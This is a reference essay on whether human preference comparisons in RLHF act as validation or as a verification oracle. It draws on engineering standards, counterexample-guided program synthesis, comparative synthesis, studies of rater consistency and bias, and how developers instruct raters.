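# Is human preference feedback in RLHF validation or another verification oracle?

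## Verification, validation and oracles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices, and then train the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method is attractive because people can often recognize a good answer without having to write down in full what makes it good.

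Engineers distinguish two ways of checking a product. Verification means checking it against a stated specification. Validation means checking that it meets the need it exists to serve, in the conditions where people will use it. The two checks can disagree, because a specification can be wrong. (This sense of the word is unrelated to the "validation set" of machine learning, the data that researchers hold back to measure a model while they tune it.)

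The human comparisons used in RLHF can be seen as validation or as another verification oracle. On the first view, the people who compare outputs bring the designers' intent into training, including the parts the designers never wrote down, so a model that does well on the comparisons probably does what its designers want. On the second view, the comparisons only verify. An oracle, in computer science, is whatever answers a learner's queries about whether its candidates are acceptable, and a verification oracle answers by a fixed standard that its own answers cannot change. The model would then learn to satisfy the comparisons much as it might learn to satisfy a test suite, and somebody would still have to find out whether the comparisons applied the right standard.

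### Two questions about a product

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as answering the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation as answering "Are we building the right product?"

The formal definitions of validation and verification are closer than the slogans suggest. Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, uses the definition from ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product fulfils the "requirements for a specific intended use or application". Notes to the entry add that validation aims to give confidence that a system can accomplish its intended use, goals and objectives in its operational environment, and that the conditions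 of use can be real or simulated. IAEA's *Design and development review, verification and validation*, a page from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a typical criterion for verification, which is that the outputs of design and development meet the input requirements.

Both definitions contain the word "requirements", so a sceptic could argue that validation is verification against a different document. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, more or less accepts this. JCGM's *validation* defines the term as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water that may also be validated for human serum. The new use raises the question of whether requirements that were adequate for water are also adequate for serum. IUPAC's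 *validation*, from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, gives the ISO definition, with the one from the measurement vocabulary in a note beneath it.

Under the measurement definition, validation may well consist of verification plus a sound judgment that the standard suits the use. So even if human comparisons in RLHF work like a verification step, they may still validate. Deciding whether they do requires finding where in RLHF anyone makes that judgment, and on what evidence.

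In the United States, the ISO definition has legal force for medical devices. As of July 2026, the rule in the government's online edition of federal regulations, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), takes its definitions from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000. It also requires makers of all devices above the lowest risk class, and of some within it, to follow the design clause of a companion standard, ISO 13485. A newer edition of ISO 9000, ISO's *Quality management* (2026), came out in May 2026 and changes some definitions, but the US rule specifies the 2015 edition.

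The rule that this one replaced, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforced until February 2026, had a more specific definition. FDA's slides on the old rule define design validation as establishing by objective evidence that specifications "conform with user needs and intended use(s)". Under that definition, testers use the device to find out whether its specifications set the right requirements. FDA dropped the separate definition when it moved to the ISO vocabulary. Its *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains that other terms in the standards, including "validation" and "design and development", already cover the concept, so by the agency's account the idea is still in force.

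FDA slides on the current rule restate Boehm's questions as two claims a manufacturer should be able to make, "I made the device correctly" and "I made the correct device". Their example of validation is a device that has to be portable. The designers define "portable" as weighing three pounds, give or take one, and fitting in an emergency bag. To validate the design, testers put production units into actual emergency bags. Suppose a unit weighs three and a half pounds and fits easily, but the crews who carry the bag have to unpack the device to reach the oxygen mask underneath. The device passes verification but fails validation. Since it already meets its specification, bringing it closer to that specification will not help, and somebody has to change the requirements.

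### A loop between a learner and a verifier

Program synthesis, which tries to generate programs automatically from a statement of what they should do, has a precise model of what happens when a learner improves against a checker. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes a family of methods in which a learner repeatedly queries an oracle. The best known is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

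A CEGIS loop starts with a candidate program from the learner. A verifier, which holds the specification, searches for an input on which the candidate violates it. If the verifier finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, and the learner looks for a new candidate that handles this input and all earlier ones. The loop stops when the verifier finds no counterexample.

The loop can go wrong even when every part of it works correctly. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts lists of numbers, and writes the specification "for every input, the output is in ascending order". The learner begins with a program that returns its input unchanged. The verifier returns the counterexample 2, 1, so the learner revises the program to swap the first two items if they are out of order. The verifier then returns 1, 3, 2, which the new program leaves unchanged. The learner's next candidate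 returns an empty list for every input. An empty list is trivially in ascending order, so the verifier finds no counterexample and the loop stops. The final program satisfies the specification but is useless to the programmer, who forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Jha and Seshia's definitions show why a better verifier would not have helped. A synthesis problem in their framework has four parts: a class of candidate programs; a domain of examples, meaning possible pieces of program behaviour; a specification Φ, the set of programs that count as correct; and an oracle interface, which fixes the types of query the learner may send and the types of response it may receive. The learner can reach Φ and the examples only through this interface. Formally, a learner maps the dialogue so far to a next query and a current candidate, so the dialogue is the only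 information about the world that can affect its final candidate.

The loop therefore cannot select for anything beyond Φ. A second programmer might need ascending lists of any content, perhaps as filler for a test, and write the same one-line specification. Because the verifier uses the same Φ for both programmers, it gives both the same answers, so the possible dialogues and results are the same despite the programmers' different needs. Jha and Seshia also define success relative to Φ, counting a procedure as solving the problem if it eventually settles on a candidate that satisfies Φ.

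The loop can therefore do no better than satisfy Φ, and it may not achieve even that. Jha and Seshia note that CEGIS is not guaranteed to terminate when the class of candidate programs is infinite. They also distinguish two kinds of query. A "correctness query" gets either a yes or a counterexample. A "counterexample query", the weaker kind that they use to model standard CEGIS, gets a counterexample if the oracle can find one and otherwise an empty response, which does not prove the program correct. A person who reads a program and finds no fault in it has given the equivalent of that empty response.

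Outside the loop, the programmer runs the finished program, sees an empty list, realizes what the specification left out and adds the missing clause. The loop can then start again with a different Φ. Validation, as engineers use the term, means looking at the product with the need in mind and rewriting the specification as a result.

### When the oracle is a person

Nothing so far requires the verifier to be a machine. Jha and Seshia remark that the oracle is usually a general-purpose decision procedure "or sometimes even a human user". Their definition restricts the types of query an oracle answers and the types of response it gives, but not what the oracle consists of. A person who checks only whether lists are in ascending order, for example, would have approved the empty list. So the fact that people make the comparisons in RLHF does not settle whether the comparisons validate anything.

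Jha and Seshia also assume that the oracle is sound, meaning that it responds correctly to every query. This assumption is harmless for a theorem prover but much less so for a person. The verifier in the sorting example was sound because every answer it gave about Φ was true, but its soundness did not establish that Φ matched what anyone wanted. A human oracle can fail in both respects, because the person may hold the wrong standard or may misapply the right one through haste or ignorance.

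When the oracle is a person, whether a problem counts as a wrong answer or a wrong specification depends partly on how we define the specification Φ. Jha and Seshia allow the oracle to hold its specification implicitly, and a person's implicit standard is hard to tell apart from their habits of judgment. If Φ is whatever this person would in fact approve, then the person is sound by definition and every problem is a gap between Φ and the designers' intent, whereas if Φ is the intent itself, the same problems are wrong answers. The choice makes no substantive difference, but an argument that switches between the two definitions midway can make a gap seem to vanish.

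The two answers to the opening question coincide if a designer answers every query in person and makes no mistakes. This designer must also know what they want in each case that comes up, whether or not they ever wrote it down, and have a full view of the product and what it does in use. The Φ behind the answers is then the designer's intent. The designer is an oracle in Jha and Seshia's sense, the learner converges (if it converges) to a program that the designer wants, and each answer also checks the product against its intended purpose. None of the designer's intent is lost, but a designer can still be wrong about what users need, and the old American rule listed user needs alongside intended use.

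RLHF differs from this case in several ways. The people who compare outputs are mostly paid raters following the designers' instructions. They see some of what the model does but little of what results from it. They answer only a small share of the queries that training generates, and a reward model trained on their answers handles the rest. How large each difference is remains mostly an empirical question.

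The comparison with synthesis has limits too. By Jha and Seshia's account, formal synthesis assumes correct labels and looks for a program that meets an explicit specification exactly, while machine learning tolerates noisy labels, has no formal specification and optimizes a cost function to a good approximation. RLHF resembles machine learning on all these points, so the convergence results for CEGIS do not carry over to it. But RLHF looks more like synthesis in how its oracle is made. Jha and Seshia note that machine learning usually takes the oracle as given, whereas designing the oracle is part of the solution in synthesis. Developers who use RLHF choose and instruct the raters and decide what the raters see. If the resulting oracle applies a poor standard, that is partly a design fault that developers can address.

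An oracle does not need a fixed standard, either. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) extends the framework to black-box oracles, which a solver can query without seeing how they work. An oracle's answer can add a constraint to the formula that a solution has to satisfy, so in the general case a later answer can overturn an earlier verdict that the formula has a solution. The paper also defines a restricted class of problems in which each oracle only reports the values of a fixed function, and verdicts in this class are final. The sorting programmer who adds a forgotten clause is doing informally what the general case permits. A verification oracle, as the opening question uses the term, belongs to the restricted class. It is less clear whether RLHF does, because developers can go back to the raters and can rewrite their instructions between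 training rounds.

### Four tests

The engineering definitions suggest four questions to ask about each step between a designer's intention and a trained model. The list is original to this reference, and no standard sets it out in this form. The fourth question has a different origin from the other three.

1. Is the standard the need itself? Boehm's second question and the phrase "specific intended use" both direct the check past the written specification. A step does poorly here if whoever judges the product consults only a document that stands in for the need.

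2. Are the conditions of use present? The definitions refer to an operational environment, and FDA asks manufacturers to validate on representative product. Simulated conditions are acceptable under the ISO notes, so a laboratory exercise can pass, provided that it simulates the use in question.

3. Can a bad result change the specification? This is an inference from the old American definition, under which validation tested whether specifications conform with needs. A check of that kind has little point if a failure can only send the product back for another attempt at the same requirements.

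4. Is the judge independent of what was optimized? Suppose that a developer adjusts a product until a particular judge approves it. The judge's approval is then weaker evidence than it would have been from someone with no part in the process.

Independent verification and validation is a practice in which a team outside the development project examines the product. Practitioners ask for this team to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. The US Army sponsored the first large programme of this kind in the early 1970s, for its Safeguard missile-defence system, and NASA has run one since 1993. The ISO definition of validation does not require this independence, and a manufacturer can validate its own device with its own staff. A step in RLHF that meets every other requirement for validation but is not independent could therefore still count as validation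 in the ordinary sense.

The question matters because of the soundness assumption. A learner can query a sound verifier a million times without making its approval less reliable, because the verifier has no errors to find. But if a judge is wrong one time in twenty, a search that keeps whatever the judge approves will tend to collect those errors, and the judge's approval of the final product may then be poor evidence of its quality. Someone who took no part in the search can still notice that the quality is low.

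The verifier in the sorting example fails the tests of need, conditions of use and revision, though its lack of independence does no harm. The ideal designer does well on need and conditions of use, and can supply a requirement that nobody had thought to write down. The designer is not independent of the optimization, because the learner trained on their answers, but a designer who makes no mistakes gives the learner nothing to exploit. Most real steps in RLHF will fall between these two cases, meeting each test to some degree. The results do not add up to a score, because a failure on need is much harder to make up for elsewhere than weak independence, which an outside evaluation can repair.

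### The RLHF pipeline

A typical RLHF project begins with a language model trained to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers written by people. The developers decide what they want from the model, write instructions for raters and recruit them. The model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a rater reads them and picks the best one. The developers fit the reward model to many such comparisons so that it can score any output, including those no rater has read. During reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, to keep it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. In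 the basic version, no person judges outputs during this stage. The developers then evaluate the trained policy and decide whether to release it, and some collect new comparisons on its outputs and repeat the cycle.

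## What a comparison tells a learner about intent

A single comparison could have kept the sorting programmer from ending up with an empty list. Suppose the programmer has to choose between 1, 2 and an empty list as the output for the input 2, 1. The programmer picks 1, 2 at once, and the choice reflects the rule missing from the specification, even if the programmer still has not thought of that rule.

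The best reason to think that comparisons serve as validation is that they may convey a standard people never wrote down. To compare outputs, a person only has to recognize the better one. If a learner can predict people's choices, even between outputs nobody has compared yet, it has presumably picked up some of that standard. Comparisons would then do well on the test of need, because the person choosing can consult the need directly.

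A choice does not reveal the reason for it, which leaves a gap in this argument. From the programmer's answer, a learner could conclude that the output should keep the input's items, or equally that longer lists are better. How much the learner finds out about intent therefore depends on which comparisons people make, what it can conclude from them, and whether those people had settled preferences to begin with.

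### Human choices against a classifier

Even specialists find it hard to write the standard down. *On Specification Data*, Booth's abstract for a 2025 machine learning workshop talk, reports that experts are bad at writing reward functions, the formulas that define what a reinforcement learning system should maximize. Even in a trivial setting, they wrote functions that suited one particular training algorithm and often failed to encode what the experts meant.

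*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early RLHF experiment on language models that compared human choices with a mechanical substitute. The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a "positive and happy" way. One version learned from a sentiment classifier, a program they had trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive ones from negative. For another version, paid labelers picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers fitted a reward model to 5,000 of these choices. Both versions then continued 1,024 new excerpts, and three labelers compared each pair of continuations. The majority preferred the version trained on human choices for 77% of the excerpts.

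So the choices contained information that the classifier lacked. Some of the gap may exist because the classifier was trained on product reviews and the task was fiction. The bigger problem is that the labelers who evaluated the models came from the same contractor as those who had supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". They write that it shows the model has learned to fit these people's judgments, but not that the judgments capture what the researchers care about. The 77% is good evidence that comparisons contain information hard to get from a ready-made measure, but much weaker evidence that this information is the designers' intent.

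Two practical details in the paper do support the case for recognition. In early trials, people found it hard to give consistent numerical scores that made fine distinctions, so the researchers asked for choices instead. The researchers also did not put their whole standard into the written instructions, and relied on about 50 comparisons they had labeled themselves to teach labelers the rest.

### Learning an objective by asking

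Program synthesis has a version of the same idea in which we can work out exactly what a comparison adds. *Comparative Synthesis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies it to designing computer networks. A network architect has to decide how much traffic each route will carry. A verifier can check the hard constraints, such as never exceeding the capacity of a link, and infinitely many designs may pass. The architect prefers some of these to others, depending on throughput (how much traffic gets through) and latency (how long it takes), but finds it difficult to write the preference as a formula.

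The learner therefore asks the architect to judge designs. In a Compare query, the learner shows the architect two designs and asks which is better, and the architect may answer "equally good". In a Propose query, the learner shows one new design and asks whether it is better than the best one so far. The learner keeps a pool of candidate objectives, each paired with the design that is best under it, and discards the objectives that conflict with the architect's answers. Wang and colleagues present this as a case of Jha and Seshia's framework with a new kind of query.

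In the paper's running example, the architect's hidden objective for throughput T and latency L is

2T − 9L − max(T − 350, 0) − 10·max(L − 28, 0)

Each unit of throughput up to 350 adds 2 points, and each unit beyond that adds 1. Each unit of latency up to 28 subtracts 9 points, and each unit beyond that subtracts 19. The architect could not state these rules, but their choices follow them. The table shows how four made-up designs score under this hidden objective and two simpler guesses a learner might try.

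| Design | T | L | Hidden objective | Guess: 2T − 9L | Guess: 2T − 26L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 28 | 448 | 448 | −28 |
| B | 400 | 32 | 422 | 512 | −32 |
| C | 300 | 20 | 420 | 420 | 80 |
| D | 340 | 25 | 455 | 455 | 30 |

Suppose the learner's current guess is 2T − 9L, which is the hidden objective without its two corrections. Under this guess, B scores 512 and A scores 448, so the learner expects the architect to prefer B. The architect answers "A", and this single answer refutes the guess.

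The architect's choice of A over B does not establish what the right objective is. A learner could explain it by supposing that the architect simply hates latency, and 2T − 26L does rank A above B. But that objective also ranks C above D, and the architect picks D when asked about those two. Choosing A over B implies that the architect weighs a unit of latency more than 12.5 times as heavily as a unit of throughput, while choosing D over C implies less than 8 times. The two answers together rule out every fixed exchange rate, so the learner now knows that the architect's trade-off changes as the numbers grow, which the architect may never have noticed.

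Wang and colleagues report that in one run on this example, the learner had a design at least as good as 97.8% of the possible ones after seven queries. They also prove that if the architect's answers are always right, the median result after n queries is at least as good as a share 2^(−1/(n+1)) of all possible designs, or about 94% for ten queries. The choice of questions matters a great deal. An earlier procedure would ask about any pair on which the remaining candidate objectives disagreed. Its designs scored only about 60% of the best possible value, and its first hundred queries hardly improved them.

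The method also worked in a small study with people. Seventeen participants, mostly networking researchers and practitioners, each chose their own policy for sharing bandwidth among four classes of traffic and answered up to ten questions. Afterward, 82% said the final recommendation was consistent or somewhat consistent with their policy. The rest were not asked, because they took part before the researchers added that question. This is close to what validation requires, since the people with the need judged the product against it. However, they judged it from numbers on a screen, without anyone running the network.

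The guarantee assumes what Wang and colleagues call a "perfect teacher", someone whose answers all agree with a single ranking. The ranking can be unwritten, or even impossible to express as a formula, but it has to stay the same throughout. An architect who realizes at the fifth question that they care more about latency than they had thought is no longer a perfect teacher. The researchers' software, Net10Q, handles such cases by running backup copies of the algorithm that each ignore some of the answers. If no objective fits all the architect's answers, the copy that fits the most answers takes over.

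The learner therefore treats a change of mind as a mistake. Under these assumptions, the architect is a verification oracle whose standard is in their head rather than in a file. Comparisons can do well on the test of need and still fail the test of revision, because an unwritten standard can be as fixed as a written one.

### Concerns that the answers cannot convey

Comparative synthesis also has a stricter limit, because the learner ranks designs only by their measurements, and somebody has to choose what to measure before the questions begin. In the running example, these measurements are throughput and latency.

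Two more designs both have a throughput of 350 and a latency of 28. One sends all of a city's traffic through a single cable, and the other splits it between two. The architect prefers the second, because cables break. But any objective based only on throughput and latency ranks the two equally. Comparing them would not help the learner choose between candidate objectives, because all of them predict a tie. If someone asks anyway and the architect answers honestly, Net10Q will discard the answer as an error because no objective fits it, and further questions will not help.

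A missing concern can do more harm if it correlates with something the learner measures. For example, split routes might tend to be longer and therefore slower. An architect who keeps choosing them for their safety will then appear not to mind latency, and the learner may recommend slow designs that rely on a single cable.

Once someone has seen the problem, it is easy to fix by adding the missing measurements. Another of the paper's scenarios includes measurements of how much traffic the network can guarantee after a failure, and a learner with these could pick up the architect's concern. But a person has to add them from outside the loop, just as the sorting programmer had to add the missing clause. The comparisons can show that measurements are missing only if someone examines the answers that did not fit.

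RLHF has one advantage here because a reward model takes the whole text of the prompt and the output as input, so nobody has to list in advance the features that might matter. Tone, accuracy and length can all affect the score. The limit still applies to anything the text does not settle, such as what happened when the user followed the advice, and raters often lack that information too.

The form of the answer also limits what a comparison tells a learner. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) study a learner that can show one piece of behaviour and ask whether it is acceptable (a membership query), or show two and ask which is better (a preference query). To connect the two kinds of query, they assume that people never prefer unacceptable behaviour to acceptable behaviour.

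One of its examples is a robot that has to reach a recharging tile. If it has been through water, it must visit a drying tile first, but it does not know this rule yet. Suppose the user prefers a route that goes from the water to the dryer to the charger over one that skips the dryer. The robot can now discard every candidate specification that accepts the second route and rejects the first. It cannot discard a specification that accepts both routes or rejects both. Shah and colleagues point out that every pattern of preferences is compatible with the specification that accepts everything and with the one that accepts nothing, so a learner that only asks for preferences can never rule out either.

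Preference queries are still useful. People tend to find them easier than membership queries and to make fewer mistakes on them, and in simulations of the robot task the learner could replace one membership query with about two extra preference queries. But the two kinds of query are not interchangeable, and RLHF in its basic form uses only comparisons. Reward models are usually fitted using only the difference between the scores of two outputs, so adding 100 points to every score would not change any of the model's predictions. If a model gives two dangerous answers to a medical question, the rater picks the less dangerous one, and it enters the training data as the preferred answer. Under the ISO definition, validation means checking whether a product fulfils the requirements for its use. Knowing that an answer is better than the alternative does not establish this, unless somebody separately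 establishes that the alternative was good enough.

Shah and colleagues' guarantee that the learner will find the right specification also assumes that the right one is among the candidates. In another example, a car learns what a passenger finds comfortable by adjusting two numbers, the longest acceptable journey time and the shortest acceptable distance from other cars. A passenger who minds hard braking cannot express this because neither number covers it, just as the network architect could not express a worry about cables.

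### Asking the same person twice

All of this assumes that people have an ordering in mind and report it more or less accurately. If they make up an answer on the spot and would make up a different one next week, a learner that fits their choices may learn very little about what they prefer.

An obvious way to test a comparison is to ask the same person to make it again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one response drew on stored information about the person and the other did not. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".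 The study then excluded slight preferences from its tests of reward models.

The sample was only ten people. A participant who moved from a preference to "about the same" also counted as having changed, so outright reversals may have been less common than the 32% suggests. But the participants were judging answers to their own questions, which is about as close to a user's need as a comparison gets. As a rough calculation, suppose each judgment matches a person's stable preference with probability p, independently of the other judgments. Two judgments then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. So the participants answered as if they had a stable preference and reported it correctly four times in five.

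People answer some questions more consistently than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of language model responses for similarity on a five-point scale. When they later saw some pairs again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the original. How alike two texts are is presumably a clearer question than which is better.

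Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the answers RLHF collects do not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on subjects they had no opinion about. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people scored a model's responses out of 100, one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, a different annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

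The overall figures are less dramatic. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of PluriHarms prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. Annotators scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. For PRISM, they report that about 20% of similar pairs received scores at least 15 points apart. But they matched those pairs by prompt, and of 135 flagged pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical responses. In the others, the person may have given different scores because the responses differed in quality. All of these figures also come from scores for single items, which people find harder to give consistently than choices between items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

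Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted psychology experiments in which people chose between photographs of faces and then defended a choice they had not made. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, the next page showed the response they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps and either didn't notice the rest or didn't mention them.

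The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary annotation the platform records the choice when the rater clicks and nobody swaps it afterwards. The participants may have chosen for good reasons and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, especially as the page showed only one of them, without a label. Their written justifications partly support this. In 34.5% of the swaps, the justification matched the response the person had chosen, while in 21% it matched the substitute. Most of the rest were too vague to match either.

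Wu's experiment is better evidence about raters' explanations than about their choices. Developers sometimes want to know why a rater preferred an output, but the rater may invent a reason afterwards. This hurts validation, because the true reason would show the developer which requirement was missing. Wu leaves to future work whether the same people would make the same choices again.

### Noise and bias

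Unstable answers can still be useful if raters' mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If each answer is right four times in five, as estimated, the majority of three independent answers is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. If each pair gets only one answer, the mistakes have to average out across similar pairs when developers fit the reward model.

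Individual answers can be quite noisy and still give a very stable estimate when combined. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split the human answers into random halves and estimated from each half which ways of placing an advertisement people preferred. The reliability of the estimates was 0.966 in one condition and 0.975 in the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between halves.

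However, adding raters makes the majority less accurate if a shared bias leads most of them to the wrong answer. Suppose raters like a confident tone, and only 40% of them choose correctly when the more confident output is worse. On such pairs, the majority of five raters is right about 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time. The reliability figures for advertising would not reveal this problem, because two random halves of the same group share the same bias.

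It matters whether inconsistent raters lean in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they do. They gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score, which compared how much the person's harm ratings varied among prompts on the same theme with how much random sets of that person's ratings varied. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful by an average of about 13 points out of 100. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators voting on whether each prompt was harmful. Leaving out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

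That is a large effect for a choice that developers might regard as routine data cleaning. It does not show that the excluded annotators were wrong. The inconsistency score never compares two answers to the same question. An annotator who considers every question about weapons dangerous will have a low score, and one who distinguishes a history question from a request for instructions may have a high one, so the score may partly separate strict annotators from those who draw finer distinctions. An appendix to the paper also reports that verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The two groups judge differently, but the data are not enough to tell which of them is closer to what the designers want.

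Some experimental evidence suggests that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after reversing some of the labels. When a random 30% were reversed, the smaller of two models changed its preference on about 20% of test pairs, compared with 40% when the same number of reversals were concentrated on the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. The concentrated reversals are a worst case, because raters who hesitate over close pairs will get only some of them wrong. But people were also least consistent on close pairs when asked again after three days.

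The learner can also introduce bias. Booth reports evidence that the usual method of inferring a reward function from preferences rests on a wrong assumption about how people express them. If so, the learner would infer a distorted reward function even from perfectly consistent answers, and more answers would again not help.

A rater can answer consistently and still apply a standard the designers did not intend. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers also had emotional support in mind. This rater would pass any test based on repeated questions. To find the mismatch, the designers would have to ask how raters interpret the question, which depends largely on the instructions the raters received.

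## How rater instructions carry the designers' standard

Most instructions leave a great deal open, so a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" has not necessarily misread them. Designers therefore seldom rely on written instructions alone. They also show raters example comparisons marked with their own choices, keep the raters whose choices match theirs, and answer questions about hard cases during the work. Unless the raters already share the designers' intent, it can shape the comparisons only through the instructions and these other steps.

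### How OpenAI taught its raters

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 with RLHF to follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. The researchers also scored candidates' written replies to delicate prompts. Candidates then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers chose subjectively among the candidates, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

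The researchers wrote detailed instructions for the raters they selected, revised them as the project went on, and settled edge cases that raters raised in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues list several influences on the model's training, including the raters' own preferences and those of OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined what the model was trained on. But they also write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

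In an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment. They hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They compared many summaries and discussed disagreements with a few early raters before drafting instructions for a larger group. New raters practised on a shared set of examples, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They held office hours and occasional video calls to discuss disputed comparisons, and let the weakest raters go.

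The written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, with more weight on those near the top. They included no firm rules for trading one quality against another. The researchers told raters they would learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback.

This is a sensible way to pass on a standard that nobody can write down. A researcher who cannot say how much accuracy a gain in clarity is worth can still label examples, and a careful rater can learn the trade-off from them, much as the learner in the network example learned the architect's. The drawback is that the rater is learning to predict the researchers' judgments. If the researchers overrate fluent prose, a well-trained rater will too, and checking the rater's labels against the researchers' won't reveal the error.

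### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether that is a flaw depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate. Suppose a rater has to decide whether an output is offensive.

In the role Coyne calls extension, the rater answers as the designers would if they had the time, so designers who disagree with an answer have no reason not to overrule it. In a second role, the answer is evidence about something the designers don't know, either a fact or the beliefs of some community, and they would be irrational to ignore it. In the third role, authority, the raters are a random or representative sample of the public and have some right to settle the question, so the designers have a reason to comply even when they think the raters are wrong. A government is in a similar position when it dislikes a decision made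 by an independent agency it set up.

Each role calls for different raters and checks. Designers who want raters to extend the designers' own judgment should pick people who share it, test them against the designers' labels, and treat disagreement as noise. Designers who want evidence about medicine should hire people who know medicine. Designers who want to find out what the public considers offensive, or to give the public a say, need a representative sample and should expect its members to disagree.

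For this reason, Coyne argues that extension rarely mixes with the other two roles. Raters have authority only if they are independent of the designers, and designers destroy that independence when they select raters for agreement, train them on worked examples and overrule their answers. Extension and evidence usually conflict because they give the rater two targets. A rater who thinks an output is harmful, but thinks the designers would call it harmless, has to choose which opinion to report. If raters choose differently, the reward model learns a blend that represents neither the designers' views nor the actual harm very well. Evidence and authority combine more easily. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picks jurors at random.

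Coyne allows an exception when designers want the model to follow a standard outside themselves, such as a community's view of what is harmful. Extending the designers' wishes then means tracking the community's view, and the designers should choose raters who are good at that.

This exception is important for validation because products usually serve the needs of people other than their designers. InstructGPT is arguably an example. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the person who wrote each prompt had wanted, so a rater who disagreed with a researcher might have understood the user better. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and criticizes the researchers for asking candidates which groups' sensitivities they could recognize, because that question suits the evidence role. But if the designers wanted a model that suited its users, the question makes sense, and the cutoff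 that counted disagreement with the researchers against a candidate is odd.

The raters' role also affects how well comparisons do on the test of revision. Under pure extension, a comparison cannot reveal that the designers' standard is wrong, because any disagreement counts as the rater's mistake. At best, the raters stand in for the ideal designer who answers every query in person. Bringing unwritten intent into training this way would be a considerable achievement, but the designers would keep all their blind spots. Under the evidence role, a surprising answer gives the designers a reason to reconsider their standard.

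### Detailed and loose instructions

Suppose the designers write that answers to medical questions should refer the user to a doctor. A user asks how long a bruise takes to fade. One output answers in a sentence, and the other adds a paragraph urging the user to make an appointment. A rater who follows the document picks the longer answer, though the designers would have found that answer absurd had they considered this case. The rater is then checking whether an answer conforms to a document, like the verifier that approved the empty list.

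The designers could instead ask raters only to pick the better answer. One rater can then reject the needless paragraph, while another may prefer it because it sounds caring. Loose instructions let raters apply their own sense of what is good, which may differ from the designers'.

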